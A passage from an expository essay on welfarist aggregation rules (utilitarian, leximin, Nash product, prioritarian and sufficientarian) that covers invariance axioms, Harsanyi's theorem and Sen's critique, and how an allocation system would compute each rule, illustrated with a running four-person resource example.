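Suppose the rule satisfies strong Pareto and there are only two people, Ana, who prefers x, and Ben, who prefers y. Their welfare is (2, 1) in x and (1, 2) in y. Because the planner may stretch each person's scale separately, these numbers carry the same information as any others in which Ana does better in x and Ben in y, so the rule must settle all such conflicts the same way. It can't call them all ties, because then (2, 1) and (3, 1) would both tie with (1, 2) and so with each other, although strong Pareto ranks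 (3, 1) higher. So either Ana wins every conflict or Ben does, which violates anonymity.

If each person's gains are measured on a separate scale, knowing their sizes doesn't help a rule compare outcomes. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, credit Sen with the reason. Comparing the sizes of a person's gains takes at least three numbers, but under independence a rule that compares two outcomes may use only two per person. Shifting and stretching a person's scale can turn those two numbers into any other two in the same order, so the rule can use only their order.

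One way out is to relax independence slightly. Shilov and colleagues describe a version in which the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on how people fare in one fixed benchmark outcome, x₀, that is no better for anyone than the outcomes under consideration. Cardinal numbers without comparisons are then enough for the Nash product, which ranks outcomes by

(w₁(x) − w₁(x₀))^c₁ × (w₂(x) − w₂(x₀))^c₂ × … × (wₙ(x) − wₙ(x₀))^cₙ

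where the exponents c are positive weights, all equal under anonymity. Shifting a person's scale changes both numbers in the bracket equally, so the difference stays the same. Stretching it multiplies every outcome's score by the same factor, so the ranking also stays the same.

If the benchmark in the four-person example is that nobody receives anything, and Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee get a, b, c and d units, their gains are 0.5a, b, 2c and 3d. The product of these gains is 3abcd, which is largest when everyone gets 3 units. This split doesn't depend on Dee benefiting six times as much from a unit as Ana, or on Ana being the worst off, because both facts are comparisons between people.

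The benchmark affects the result considerably. Suppose that in the benchmark Cho also loses an existing service and is at 5 instead of 9. The best allocation then gives Cho 1.5 units and the others 3.5 each, because the rule counts the restored service as part of Cho's gain. Unlike the range normalisation that Hall and colleagues criticise, a fixed benchmark stops people from changing the result by adding a bad option to the list. But whoever sets the benchmark has a large influence on who gets what.

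### Comparing gains: the sum

If the planner can compare people's gains but not their levels, the rule must be a weighted sum of welfare. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal, so the rule is utilitarian. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove the utilitarian result from independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and invariance under unit comparability. Blackorby and colleagues need only weak Pareto, and invariance only to shifts in the zero point of each person's scale.

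The main step is to show that two lists with the same total must tie. For example, (4, 10) and (6, 8) both add up to 14. Since levels aren't comparable, the planner may subtract 4 from the first person's number in both lists and 8 from the second person's. The lists become (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are the same except that the two people have swapped places. They therefore tie by anonymity, and so do the original lists. The same method works for any two pairs with equal totals. For larger groups, Blackorby and colleagues sort both lists, subtract the smaller number in each position and repeat until only zeros remain.

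Now suppose one list has a larger total. Lowering everyone in it by the same amount until the totals match gives a list that ties with the other. The original is better for everyone than the lowered list, so by weak Pareto it ranks above both. The rule therefore orders lists by their totals.

This is a weaker argument for utilitarianism than it looks. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the rule's lack of concern for how welfare is distributed comes directly from the invariance axiom. A planner who can't tell who is worse off can't give that person priority. Anyone who thinks that level comparisons make sense can reject the premise. (Harsanyi's theorem reaches the sum by a different route, through preferences about risk.)

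Nebel also finds a problem with using anonymity. If it makes no sense to compare Ana's level with Ben's, it makes no sense to say that they have swapped levels. One can restate anonymity in terms of gains, so that the ranking depends only on which gains and losses occur and not on who has them. But Nebel shows that this version and strong Pareto together imply the utilitarian rule without any invariance axiom, so a critic of utilitarianism would have little reason to accept this version.

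### Comparing levels: leximin or its opposite

Now suppose the planner can tell who is better off but not by how much. Two people have welfare (9, 10) in one outcome and (1, 10.1) in another. Most people would choose the first, since the worse-off person gains 8 and the other loses 0.1. An increasing function can turn 1 into 4, 9 into 4.1, 10 into 5 and 10.1 into 10. The outcomes become (4.1, 5) and (4, 10), the trade that illustrated Hammond equity. The rule must still choose the first, even though the worse-off person now gains 0.1 and the other loses 5, because the order of the welfare levels hasn't changed.

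D'Aspremont and Gevers show that a rule with independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and level comparability must always side with the worse-off person in a conflict between two people, or always with the better-off one. The same side must win every such conflict because some increasing function connects any two of them. Adding an axiom they call minimal equity rules out "leximax", the rule that makes the best-off person as well off as possible, then the next best-off, and so on. This leaves only leximin, under which the worst-off person with anything at stake prevails however many better-off people lose. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe this as a dictatorship by whoever has the lowest affected rank.

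This result depends on separability. A rule that maximises median welfare also needs only level comparisons, and it satisfies weak Pareto and anonymity. But it violates separability, because whose welfare is the median depends on people whom the decision doesn't affect. Shilov and colleagues use an equity condition to derive maximin without requiring strong Pareto or separability.

These changes of scale affect the sum and leximin differently in the two sample allocations. Lowering all of Cho's numbers by 8 is permitted if only gains are comparable between people. Replacing everyone's w with 100 − 100/w, which increases with w when w is positive, is permitted if only levels are comparable.

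| Scale | Sum, 3 units each | Sum, 6 to Ana, 6 to Ben | Lowest, 3 units each | Lowest, 6 to Ana, 6 to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 46 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Cho's numbers lowered by 8 | 48.5 | 38 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 100 − 100/w for everyone | 350.2 | 355.6 | 71.4 | 80 |

After Cho's scale is shifted, equal shares still have the larger sum, by the same margin of 10.5. But leximin now favours equal shares too, because Cho has become the worst-off person in the other allocation. With the common function, leximin still favours Ana and Ben, and the sum now does too.

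Leximin can need less information than a rule that adds up people's gains. Suppose a planner has only life-satisfaction ratings. If a given rating means the same level of welfare for everyone but the steps between ratings are uneven, the planner can rank people by welfare, as leximin requires, but can't add up their gains. D'Aspremont and Gevers think leximin has no real advantage here, since an observer who can compare people at all could compare both their levels and their gains. That may be true of an ideal observer, but it isn't true of a planner with only these ratings.

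### Comparing both

With full comparability, the planner can use levels and gains, and many more rules become available. Shilov and colleagues, following the economist Kevin Roberts, give the general form as average welfare plus a term that depends on how far each person is from the average. If all those distances double, the term must double too. One example is

average − γ × (average − lowest)

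where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 this is the utilitarian rule and at γ = 1 it is maximin. The average is 14.125 when everyone gets 3 units and 11.5 when Ana and Ben get 6 each, and the lowest welfare is 3.5 and 5. Equal shares rank higher if γ is below about 0.64, and the split between Ana and Ben ranks higher above that. Hall and colleagues' combination of the average with the Gini index also has this form, since multiplying the index by the average cancels the average in its denominator and leaves a multiple of the gaps between people.

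Like the Gini formula, these in-between rules are generally not separable. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers left open which rules besides the sum and leximin satisfy full comparability, separability, strong Pareto, anonymity and minimal equity. Blackorby and colleagues report two answers from 1978. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed that any such rule must be leximin or follow the sum whenever totals differ. Eric Maskin proved that, with at least three people, adding continuity leaves only the utilitarian rule. So if the zero and the unit of welfare are both arbitrary, a designer who wants separability has to choose between the sum and leximin, and can't use even a mildly prioritarian curve.

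### What the prioritarian and sufficientarian rules add

A prioritarian rule adds up g(w), so it needs gains in g(w) to be comparable between people. Blackorby and colleagues prove that these rules keep their ranking only under changes of scale that preserve such comparisons. They doubt that anyone could justify this kind of comparability unless g is a straight line, and conclude that the utilitarian rule has an important advantage. A prioritarian can answer that g expresses how much a gain in welfare matters morally, rather than measuring welfare, and that it can do so only once the welfare scale is fixed.

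How much of the scale the planner must fix depends on the curve. The Atkinson family consists of the logarithm and powers of w, such as √w and −1/w. Doubling everybody's number multiplies every √w score by √2, so the ranking stays the same. Adding the same constant to everybody's number can reverse the ranking, so these rules need a meaningful zero. Blackorby and colleagues suggest setting zero at a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding for the person who lives it.

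Nebel notes that if welfare can be negative as well as positive, no continuous prioritarian rule keeps the same ranking under every change to the unit used for everyone's welfare. The closest rule in Blackorby and colleagues' survey that does keep its ranking counts each unit of welfare below zero more heavily than each unit above it, but it is indifferent to transfers between two people on the same side of zero.

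The Kolm-Pollak form avoids this problem. It adds up −e^(−w/λ), where λ is a fixed amount of welfare. Adding a constant to everybody's number multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't depend on where zero is set. Changing the unit can change the ranking, though, unless λ changes with it. Nebel's example can be checked with λ = 10. The rule ranks (10, 10) above (5, 20), with scores of −0.736 and −0.742. Halving all the numbers while keeping λ at 10 reverses the order, and (2.5, 10) ranks above (5, 5), with scores of −1.147 and −1.213.

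The headcount rule depends only on who has enough, so its ranking stays the same if we apply the same increasing function to everyone's welfare and to the threshold. For example, if we replace each welfare level w with 100 − 100/w, a threshold of 10 becomes 90, and the same people have enough as before. The threshold must therefore describe a kind of life, which the number 10 labels on one scale.

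The shortfall version of sufficientarianism also needs to compare gains, but only below the threshold, so there is no need to measure how far above it anyone is. With a threshold of 10, the outcome (2, 9) has a total shortfall of 9 and (5, 5) has one of 10, so (2, 9) ranks higher. If each welfare level w is rescaled to 100 − 100/w, the threshold becomes 90 and the shortfalls become about 41 and 20, so (5, 5) ranks higher.

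### Real changes and changes of scale

The invariance method may rule out too much, because it treats a change in people's lives the same way as a change in how one measures them. Sen raised this objection in 1977. If everyone's welfare numbers double, everyone might be better off, or the planner might have started using a unit half as large.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, describe a policy that seems reasonable but that the standard method excludes. Society prefers the higher total welfare, but gives priority to the worst off whenever anyone falls below a certain level. Two people have welfare (40, 70) in x and (50, 50) in y. Society prefers x because its total is higher, 110 against 100. Then everyone's welfare falls by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), which is low enough that society prefers y. If the unit of measurement is then halved,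 nobody's life changes, so society should still prefer y. But the numbers are again (40, 70) and (50, 50), and by independence society must prefer x.

Morreau and Weymark's solution gives the rule the scale as well as the numbers. Independence then applies only between cases measured on the same scale, and invariance applies only when the scale is all that has changed. Nebel goes further and replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they represent. Doubling everybody's welfare is then always a real change, and there is no obvious reason why the ranking must stay the same.

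Nebel describes a rule that avoids the choice between leximin and leximax. It ranks outcomes by how many people are above a certain level and breaks ties by leximin. It satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, and it requires knowing only who is above whom and who is above the level. In the same way, a collector who wants rocks above a certain hardness needs only the order that the Mohs scale gives. A related rule avoids Arrow's conclusion by counting how many people exceed a level specific to each of them. It breaks ties by a fixed order of people, which is hard to defend, but the count needs no comparison between people.

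Defenders of invariance can reply that nobody could find out whether such a rule had given the right answer. If we can judge how well off someone is only by comparison with other lives, no evidence would reveal that everyone's life is better than we think by the same amount in every outcome. Yet correcting that mistake might change how a rule with a fixed level ranks the outcomes. Nebel accepts that, other things equal, a theory without such levels is preferable. But he argues that a correct ranking need not be one we can always discover, and that we may sometimes have reason to think one outcome better before we know how well off everyone is.

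Before a system can carry out the rule, someone must tie the rule's constants (the threshold, the zero or λ) to something the system can recognise in its data, such as a life with secure housing and enough food. Nebel's argument justifies using prioritarian and sufficientarian rules without full numerical measurement, but the designer still has to make this link. The table lists what each rule requires.

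| Rule | Comparisons between people | Constant to fix | Changes of scale that preserve the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Gains | None | A separate shift for each person, a common change of unit |
| Leximin | Levels | None | Any common increasing function |
| Prioritarian, Atkinson | Levels, gains and ratios | The zero | A common change of unit |
| Prioritarian, Kolm-Pollak | Levels and gains | An amount of welfare, λ | A common shift |
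| Sufficientarian, headcount | Levels against the threshold | The threshold | Any common increasing function, applied to the threshold too |
| Sufficientarian, shortfall | Levels against the threshold, gains below it | The threshold | A common shift or change of unit, applied to the threshold too |
| Average with an inequality term | Levels and gains | The weight on inequality | A common shift or change of unit |
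| Nash product | None | The benchmark outcome | A separate shift and change of unit for each person |

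## The utilitarian rule: the largest sum of welfare

Jeremy Bentham said in the eighteenth century to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person and take the balance. Greaves (2017) notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never tried to justify the adding. The invariance proof justifies it only for a planner who can't tell who is better off, but an argument by the economist John Harsanyi also covers planners who can.

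### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from gambles. His theorem has three premises.

- Each person's ranking of gambles follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory.
- The planner's ranking of gambles follows the same theory, with the planner's own numbers.
- Strong Pareto and Pareto indifference apply to gambles as well as to outcomes. This is called ex ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

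It follows that the planner ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows that the proof needs little more than coin tosses. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utility scales each run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The planner's scale is 0 when both have their worst outcome and 1 when both have their best. In one coin toss, heads leads to (0.6, 0.3), with Ana at 0.6 and Ben at 0.3, and tails leads to (0, 0). In another, heads leads to (0.6, 0) and tails to (0, 0.3). Either way, Ana has an even chance of 0.6 or 0, and Ben has an even chance of 0.3 or 0. The tosses are equally good for both people, so they are equally good overall. The planner's score for (0.6, 0.3) must therefore equal the score for (0.6, 0) plus the score for (0, 0.3).

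A utility of 0.6 for Ana means that she is indifferent between that outcome and a 60% chance of her best one, with her worst otherwise. Ben stays at 0 in both cases, so (0.6, 0) is as good overall as a 60% chance of (1, 0). If the planner's score for (1, 0) is A, the score for (0.6, 0) is therefore 0.6A. If the score for (0, 1) is B, the score for (0.6, 0.3) is 0.6A + 0.3B, a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's theorem does not guarantee that A and B are treated equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal treatment by adding a form of anonymity, which requires comparisons between people that the theorem does not provide. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey explain that Harsanyi's argument avoids Arrow's impossibility result by requiring expected utility and dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives.

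### Is it a sum of welfare?

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent people's attitudes to gambles, and Amartya Sen objected that they need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose a person with well-being w has utility √w. A planner who adds up utilities then ranks well-being levels of (5, 5) above (10, 0), because the utilities sum to 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second, although total well-being is the same. This planner meets all of Harsanyi's premises but is a prioritarian. Sen concluded that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such".

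John Weymark added that even the use of a sum depends partly on how utility is written down. Squaring a person's utility numbers, if none is negative, leaves the ranking they describe unchanged. A planner who recorded everyone's preferences as squared numbers would have to add the square roots of those numbers to reach the same decisions.

The theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that its premises lead to the utilitarian rule if the right attitude to risk in one's own well-being is neutral, and to a prioritarian rule if it is cautious. The argument for the utilitarian rule therefore also needs neutrality about risk in well-being, known as Bernoulli's hypothesis, which is hard to believe at first. Adler's lottery method assumes this hypothesis, so a designer who uses the method and accepts Harsanyi's premises must accept the utilitarian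 rule. Adler avoids this conclusion by rejecting one of those premises, ex ante Pareto.

Harsanyi replied that a planner who maximises a sum of utilities in every decision but refuses to call them welfare is a utilitarian in disguise. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had good reason to. In her view, "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory supplied one. She compares well-being to the size of boxes. One box is clearly bigger than another if it won't fit through a door that the other fits through, but "twice the size" could refer to length, area or volume. If "twice the gain in well-being" is just as indefinite, Harsanyi was free to define it by gambles, and the dispute is about words.

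That reply limits the theorem's use in practice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other ways to put well-being on a scale. One asks how many years in a given state are as good as one year in a better state, and another counts the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice. If a system's welfare numbers come from one of these methods, or from satisfaction ratings, Harsanyi's theorem does not justify adding them up unless they also match people's attitudes to gambles.

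Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen more directly. They begin with a classical utilitarian who has welfare numbers for everyone and ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, the extended ranking must also follow a weighted sum of utilities, so the two sums put the risk-free outcomes in the same order. Suppose Ana's welfare rises by 1 and Ben's falls by 1. Total welfare stays the same, so Ana's weighted utility must rise by exactly as much as Ben's falls. This is true wherever they start, so a unit of welfare always adds the same amount of utility, and utility is welfare on another scale. Any other planner who meets the premises must then maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

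The argument depends heavily on the assumption about extending the ranking. If we instead assume that the ranking of a prioritarian who adds up √w extends to gambles, the same steps show that utility is √w on another scale. Every planner who meets the premises is then a prioritarian. The two assumptions can't both be true, and choosing between them again means deciding what attitude to risk in well-being is correct. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen, not to have established utilitarianism.

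They also accept that one can reject the premises, and the coin tosses illustrate a reason to do so. Ana and Ben always get the same outcome in one toss, while one of them always ends up with nothing in the other. Anyone who cares about equality may prefer the first, but ex ante Pareto rules out that preference.

### When the premises hold only roughly

No real system respects unanimous preferences perfectly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) keeps expected utility theory intact and relaxes only the Pareto premise, by an amount ε. If x is at least as good as y for everyone, the planner may still score x below y, but by no more than ε. Nascimento proves that this condition holds exactly when some weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, stays within ε/2 of the planner's score for every option.

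In one of Nascimento's examples, one person wants outcome 1, another wants to avoid it, and neither cares whether outcome 2 or outcome 3 happens instead. Suppose the planner scores the outcomes 0, 0.9 and 1. The planner then prefers outcome 3 to outcome 2 although neither person does, which violates the premise by 0.1. A weight of 0.9 on the person who wants to avoid outcome 1, plus a constant of 0.05, gives scores of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, each 0.05 away from the planner's. If the planner instead scores the outcomes 0, 0 and 1, the violation is as large as the whole scale, and no weighted sum fits better than giving all three a score of 0.5.

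A planner who picks the highest-scoring option therefore loses at most ε of the weighted sum. But even when the loss is small, the chosen allocation can be very different from the best one. If Cho gained 2.99 per unit instead of 2, giving all 12 units to Cho rather than Dee would lower the total by only 0.12. The weights may also be very unequal, and some may be zero.

Disagreement about probabilities is harder to handle. The forum post *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* argues that Harsanyi's utilitarianism requires a lot of precise information and covers only cases where the probabilities are known. Philippe Mongin showed that when people differ in both tastes and beliefs, the exact Pareto premise can force the planner to adopt one person's tastes and one person's probabilities. Nascimento shows that a small tolerance lets the planner average people's probabilities, provided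 their tastes are nearly the same.

### How to compute the largest sum

If the resource is divisible, the system can find the best allocation by setting a single threshold for the welfare per unit that the last bit of the resource must produce to be worth giving to someone. Each person's share grows until the gain per unit from a little more falls to the threshold. If the shares add up to more than the supply, the system raises the threshold, and if they add up to less, it lowers it.

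At the final price, each person's share maximizes their gain minus the price of their units, so no other division of the 12 units can give a higher total of these differences. The total price of the 12 units is the same however the system divides them, so no other division can give a higher total gain either.

Suppose gains diminish, so that x units raise Ana's welfare by 0.5√x, Ben's by √x, Cho's by 2√x and Dee's by 3√x. The search for the price then goes like this.

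| Price | Ana | Ben | Cho | Dee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 6.25 | 9.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14.25 |
| 0.545 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 3.37 | 7.58 | 11.99 |

The best shares are about 0.2, 0.8, 3.4 and 7.6 units, and final welfare is about (2.2, 6.9, 12.7, 28.3).

With the constant gains in the original example, the system doesn't need the search. If the required gain per unit is above 3, nobody receives anything, and if it is below 3, Dee's share grows without limit. The system only has to find the person with the largest gain per unit. That is Dee, who gets all 12 units. Final welfare is (2, 6, 9, 56), with a sum of 73.

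If the resource comes in whole units and gains diminish, the system hands out the units one at a time, each to whoever would gain most from it. With the square-root gains, this gives Ana nothing, Ben 1 unit, Cho 3 and Dee 8. It takes 12 steps whether there are four people or 40, so the system doesn't have to score every possible division.

Different indivisible goods are just as easy to allocate if values are additive, meaning that a good's value to someone doesn't depend on what else they receive. The system gives each good to whoever values it most. With 12 different goods and four people, it needs to check only 48 values, even though there are 16,777,216 possible allocations.

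This fails when goods interact. Suppose Ana values a projector and a screen at 1 each separately but at 10 together, while Ben values each at 4 regardless. Allocating the goods one at a time gives both to Ben for a total of 8, but giving both to Ana produces 10. When many goods interact in arbitrary ways, no known method finds the largest sum quickly in every case.

When one person's gain doesn't depend on what others receive, the utilitarian rule takes the least computation of the four and is the easiest to spread over many machines. The total is a sum of separate terms, one for each person, and only the limited supply connects them. Each machine can therefore handle its own group of people without sharing their personal data. A coordinator sends out a cutoff for the welfare gain per unit, each machine sends back the total amount its people would receive at that cutoff, and the coordinator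 adjusts the cutoff to fit the supply. Every message is a single number, however many people the machine handles. A prioritarian rule can be divided in the same way, but it also needs each person's welfare level, such as Ana's starting welfare of 2, which the utilitarian rule doesn't use.

### What exact maximisation does

For the same reason, the rule would still give everything to Dee if Ana started at −100. Mathematicians call an allocation that gives everything to one person a corner solution. Maximising total welfare always leads to one when each person's gain per unit is constant, unless there is a tie for the largest gain. If Dee's gain fell from 3 to 1.99 per unit, all 12 units would move to Cho, so errors in the estimated gains can move the whole supply.

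A system that accepted a good total instead of the maximum might find more even allocations. Giving Dee 11 units and Ana 1 produces a total of 70.5, which is 97% of the maximum, but an exact maximiser never chooses it.

The square-root version looks fairer because everyone gets something, but it applies the same rule to different returns. If all four had the same square-root curve, each would get 3 units. The argument for redistribution that Robbins attacked relies on this kind of similarity, but Ana gets less welfare from each unit than Dee does.

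Sen described this problem in the 1970s. He imagined a person with a disability who gets half as much welfare from any income as someone else does. If welfare rises with the square root of income, the utilitarian rule gives the disabled person a fifth of the two people's combined income, which leaves that person with a quarter of the other's welfare. The rule therefore makes the disadvantage worse, since an equal split would leave the disabled person with half of the other's welfare.

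But the rule isn't biased against Ana as such, and it favors improving her situation if that produces the largest total. Suppose that 4 of the 12 units could buy equipment that raised her gain from 0.5 to 5 per unit. An AI following the rule would buy the equipment and give her the other 8 units, which would add 40 to the total, while giving Dee all 12 units would add 36. If the equipment raised Ana's gain only to 4 per unit, helping her would add only 32, so Dee would get all 12 units.

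In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick took this to the extreme by imagining a "utility monster", a being who always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. The utilitarian rule seems to require everyone to give up everything to this being. Dee is a milder example. If 4 of the units that Ana already had could be moved to Dee, Ana's welfare would fall by 2 and Dee's would rise by 12. Supporters of the rule often concede that it has such implications. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* calls the theorem a compelling argument but accepts that the rule may demand extreme sacrifices and inequality.

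### Three replies

Many utilitarians reply that no such being exists, because real returns diminish. But one person can still get nearly everything when returns diminish. If Dee's gain were 30√x instead of 3√x, Dee would get 11.93 of the 12 units. And if a system distributes only a small amount compared with what people already have, each person's returns barely diminish over that amount. Dee gets all 12 units as long as Dee's twelfth does more good than Cho's first.

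A stronger version of this reply puts a ceiling on welfare. Nebel suggests in a forum comment that utility monsters require something beyond Harsanyi's premises, such as unbounded utilities. If Dee's welfare couldn't rise above 38, Dee would get 6 units and Cho the other 6, for a final welfare of (2, 6, 21, 38). The ceiling limits how much one person can get, but Ana still gets nothing until Dee, Cho and Ben have all reached their ceilings.

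The philosopher Derek Parfit replied in the 1980s that we can't imagine the monster's life, so our intuitions about it are unreliable. We probably picture a greedy person instead of a being whose life is millions of times better than ours. This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the extreme case. But Dee gains only six times as much per unit as Ana, which is easy to imagine, and many people would still object to raising Dee from 20 to 56 while Ana stays at 2. Some intuitions about ordinary cases agree with the rule, though. Few people object when the only dose of a drug goes to a patient it will cure instead of one it will barely help.

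Nozick's own answer was that rights are constraints on what anyone may do, not goods to maximise. A system can apply this by ruling out allocations that violate rights before it looks for the largest sum. A rule against taking what people already have would protect Ana's 4 units from Dee, but it would not get Ana any of the 12 new units, because giving them all to Dee takes nothing from Ana.

A guaranteed minimum would help Ana, but the optimiser will give her only that minimum. If everyone must get at least 1 unit, Ana, Ben and Cho get 1 each and Dee gets 9, for a total welfare of 67.5. The guarantee lowers the total by 5.5. Ana's unit accounts for 2.5 of that loss, Ben's for 2 and Cho's for 1. The utilitarian rule can't be used to judge whether the guarantee is worth this loss, because it counts any loss in the total as a mistake.

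## The prioritarian rule: gains count for more the worse off the recipient

Under the utilitarian rule, Ana's guaranteed unit lowered total welfare by 2.5. Anyone who thinks the guarantee was worth that loss needs a rule that gives her gains more weight than Dee's. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit called this idea the Priority View: "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

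He took his main example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. If the family moves to a city, the second child can have special treatment, and the healthy child's welfare is 20 and the disabled child's is 10. If it moves to a suburb, the healthy child flourishes, and their welfare is 25 and 9. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and he called moving to the city egalitarian.

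Parfit pointed out that someone could choose the city without caring about equality. An egalitarian, in his sense, thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, and so must accept that if every sighted person went blind, the world would be better in one respect, even though nobody gained. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. A prioritarian sees no improvement in any respect, because the loss doesn't help those who were already blind.

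Parfit compared being badly off to living at high altitude. People high up find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, a gain to Ana matters more because her welfare is 2, and it would matter just as much if Dee did not exist.

Prioritarians and egalitarians differ more in their reasons than in their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) reports a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total welfare minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian and a prioritarian could therefore build systems that make identical allocations.

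### The case from the axioms

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has done most to turn Parfit's idea into a policy tool, and his case for it starts from axioms. Any ranking that satisfies Pareto indifference, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity and the Pigou-Dalton principle must be prioritarian. With at least three people, separability and continuity mean that an outcome's score is a sum with one term per person, each a function of that person's welfare. Anonymity makes the function the same for everyone, and strong Pareto makes it rise with welfare. Pigou-Dalton makes it rise more slowly at higher levels of welfare, because moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one must add more to the worse-off person's term than it takes from the other's.

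So a designer who accepts the other axioms must choose between the utilitarian and prioritarian rules by deciding whether to accept Pigou-Dalton. Adler argues for it by comparing people's claims. Suppose Iris is better off than Juan, and a transfer would lower her welfare by exactly as much as it raised his. She has a claim against the transfer and he has a claim for it. Since the amounts are equal, only their welfare levels could make one claim stronger, and if those levels matter at all, Juan's claim is stronger.

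Utilitarians deny that a gain counts for more when the recipient is worse off. Their rival axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Difference Comparison, settles every two-person conflict in favour of whoever has more to gain or lose. It leads to the utilitarian rule, just as Pigou-Dalton leads away from it. Neither axiom is neutral, so people with opposite intuitions about Iris and Juan are unlikely to resolve their disagreement by citing theorems.

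Separability has opponents too. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, imagines space travellers who could divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose people would benefit from it. He thinks the travellers should sacrifice more to do this if those people are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off. A prioritarian disagrees, because the people's welfare and their gain are the same in both cases. Parfit's remark that research into ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether someone should have a child now supports separability, because under a rule that isn't separable, the welfare of people long dead can affect today's allocation.

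The philosopher John Broome has doubted whether prioritarianism is a separate view, since the prioritarian sum is also a utilitarian sum of the numbers g(w). One can reply that g(w) measures moral importance rather than welfare, but this works only if the designer first settles the welfare scale for independent reasons. If a database column labelled "utility" already contains g(w), a program that adds it up is running a prioritarian rule.

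### Two families of curves

Parfit gave no formula for g and said that people must use their judgement about how much priority to give. A program needs a number. In the Atkinson family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, the number is γ:

- g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), for γ ≥ 0 other than 1
- g(w) = log w, for γ = 1

A small gain to someone at level w is weighted by the slope of the curve there, 1/w^γ. (This γ is not the one in the earlier formulas that combined an average with an inequality term.) At γ = 0 every gain has the same weight and the rule is utilitarian. At γ = 1 a small gain to Ana, who is at 2, weighs ten times as much as the same gain to Dee, who is at 20, and at γ = 2 it weighs a hundred times as much. As γ grows without limit, the rule approaches leximin.

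The square root used to score the first sample allocations is γ = 0.5, apart from a constant factor. It gives only mild priority to the worse off. In Nagel's example of the children, the square-root rule chooses the suburb, and so does the logarithm (γ = 1). If we take Parfit's figures literally, which he warned against, the rule chooses the city only when γ exceeds about 1.9.

The Kolm-Pollak form adds up −e^(−w/λ) across people, so the weight on a small gain is proportional to e^(−w/λ). A smaller λ gives more priority to the worse off. With λ = 10, a small gain to Ana counts about six times as much as the same gain to Dee.

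The relative weight of two people's gains depends on the ratio of their welfare levels under an Atkinson rule, and on the difference between those levels under a Kolm-Pollak rule. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether someone thinks proportional or absolute gaps matter.

### Leaky transfers

Few people have a feeling for whether γ should be 1 or 2, so it is more concrete to ask how much welfare may be lost in a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. Under an Atkinson rule, a small transfer from a person at H to a person at L is an improvement as long as the share lost is below 1 − (L/H)^γ.

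| Rule | Largest loss, Dee at 20 to Ana at 2 | Same, after adding 10 to both |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| γ = 0.5 | 68% | 37% |
| γ = 1 | 90% | 60% |
| γ = 2 | 99% | 84% |
| Kolm-Pollak, λ = 10 | 83% | 83% |

Moving a unit of the resource from Dee to Ana is a leaky transfer in this sense. Dee loses 3 and Ana gains 0.5, so about 83% of the welfare is lost. The move is an improvement under the rule with γ = 1 but not with γ = 0.5, and the threshold is about 0.78. The limit applies to small transfers and tightens as the gap closes, so a planner who keeps moving units will eventually have to stop.

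The same arithmetic also lets us infer γ from people's answers. If someone would move welfare from Dee to Ana as long as at least a third of it arrived, their γ is about 0.48.

### Filling people up

The computation resembles the utilitarian one, except that the system compares weighted gains. It multiplies each person's gain per unit by the weight at their current welfare, gives the next bit of the resource to whoever has the highest weighted gain, and continues until the supply runs out. Everyone who receives anything ends up with the same weighted gain per unit, and everyone else has a lower one.

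This finds the best allocation because the score is concave. If no small shift between two people raises the score, no large shift does either, so the system can't get stuck at an allocation that is better only than similar ones. For the same reason, a learning system that improves by small adjustments works well with this objective, but not with the headcount.

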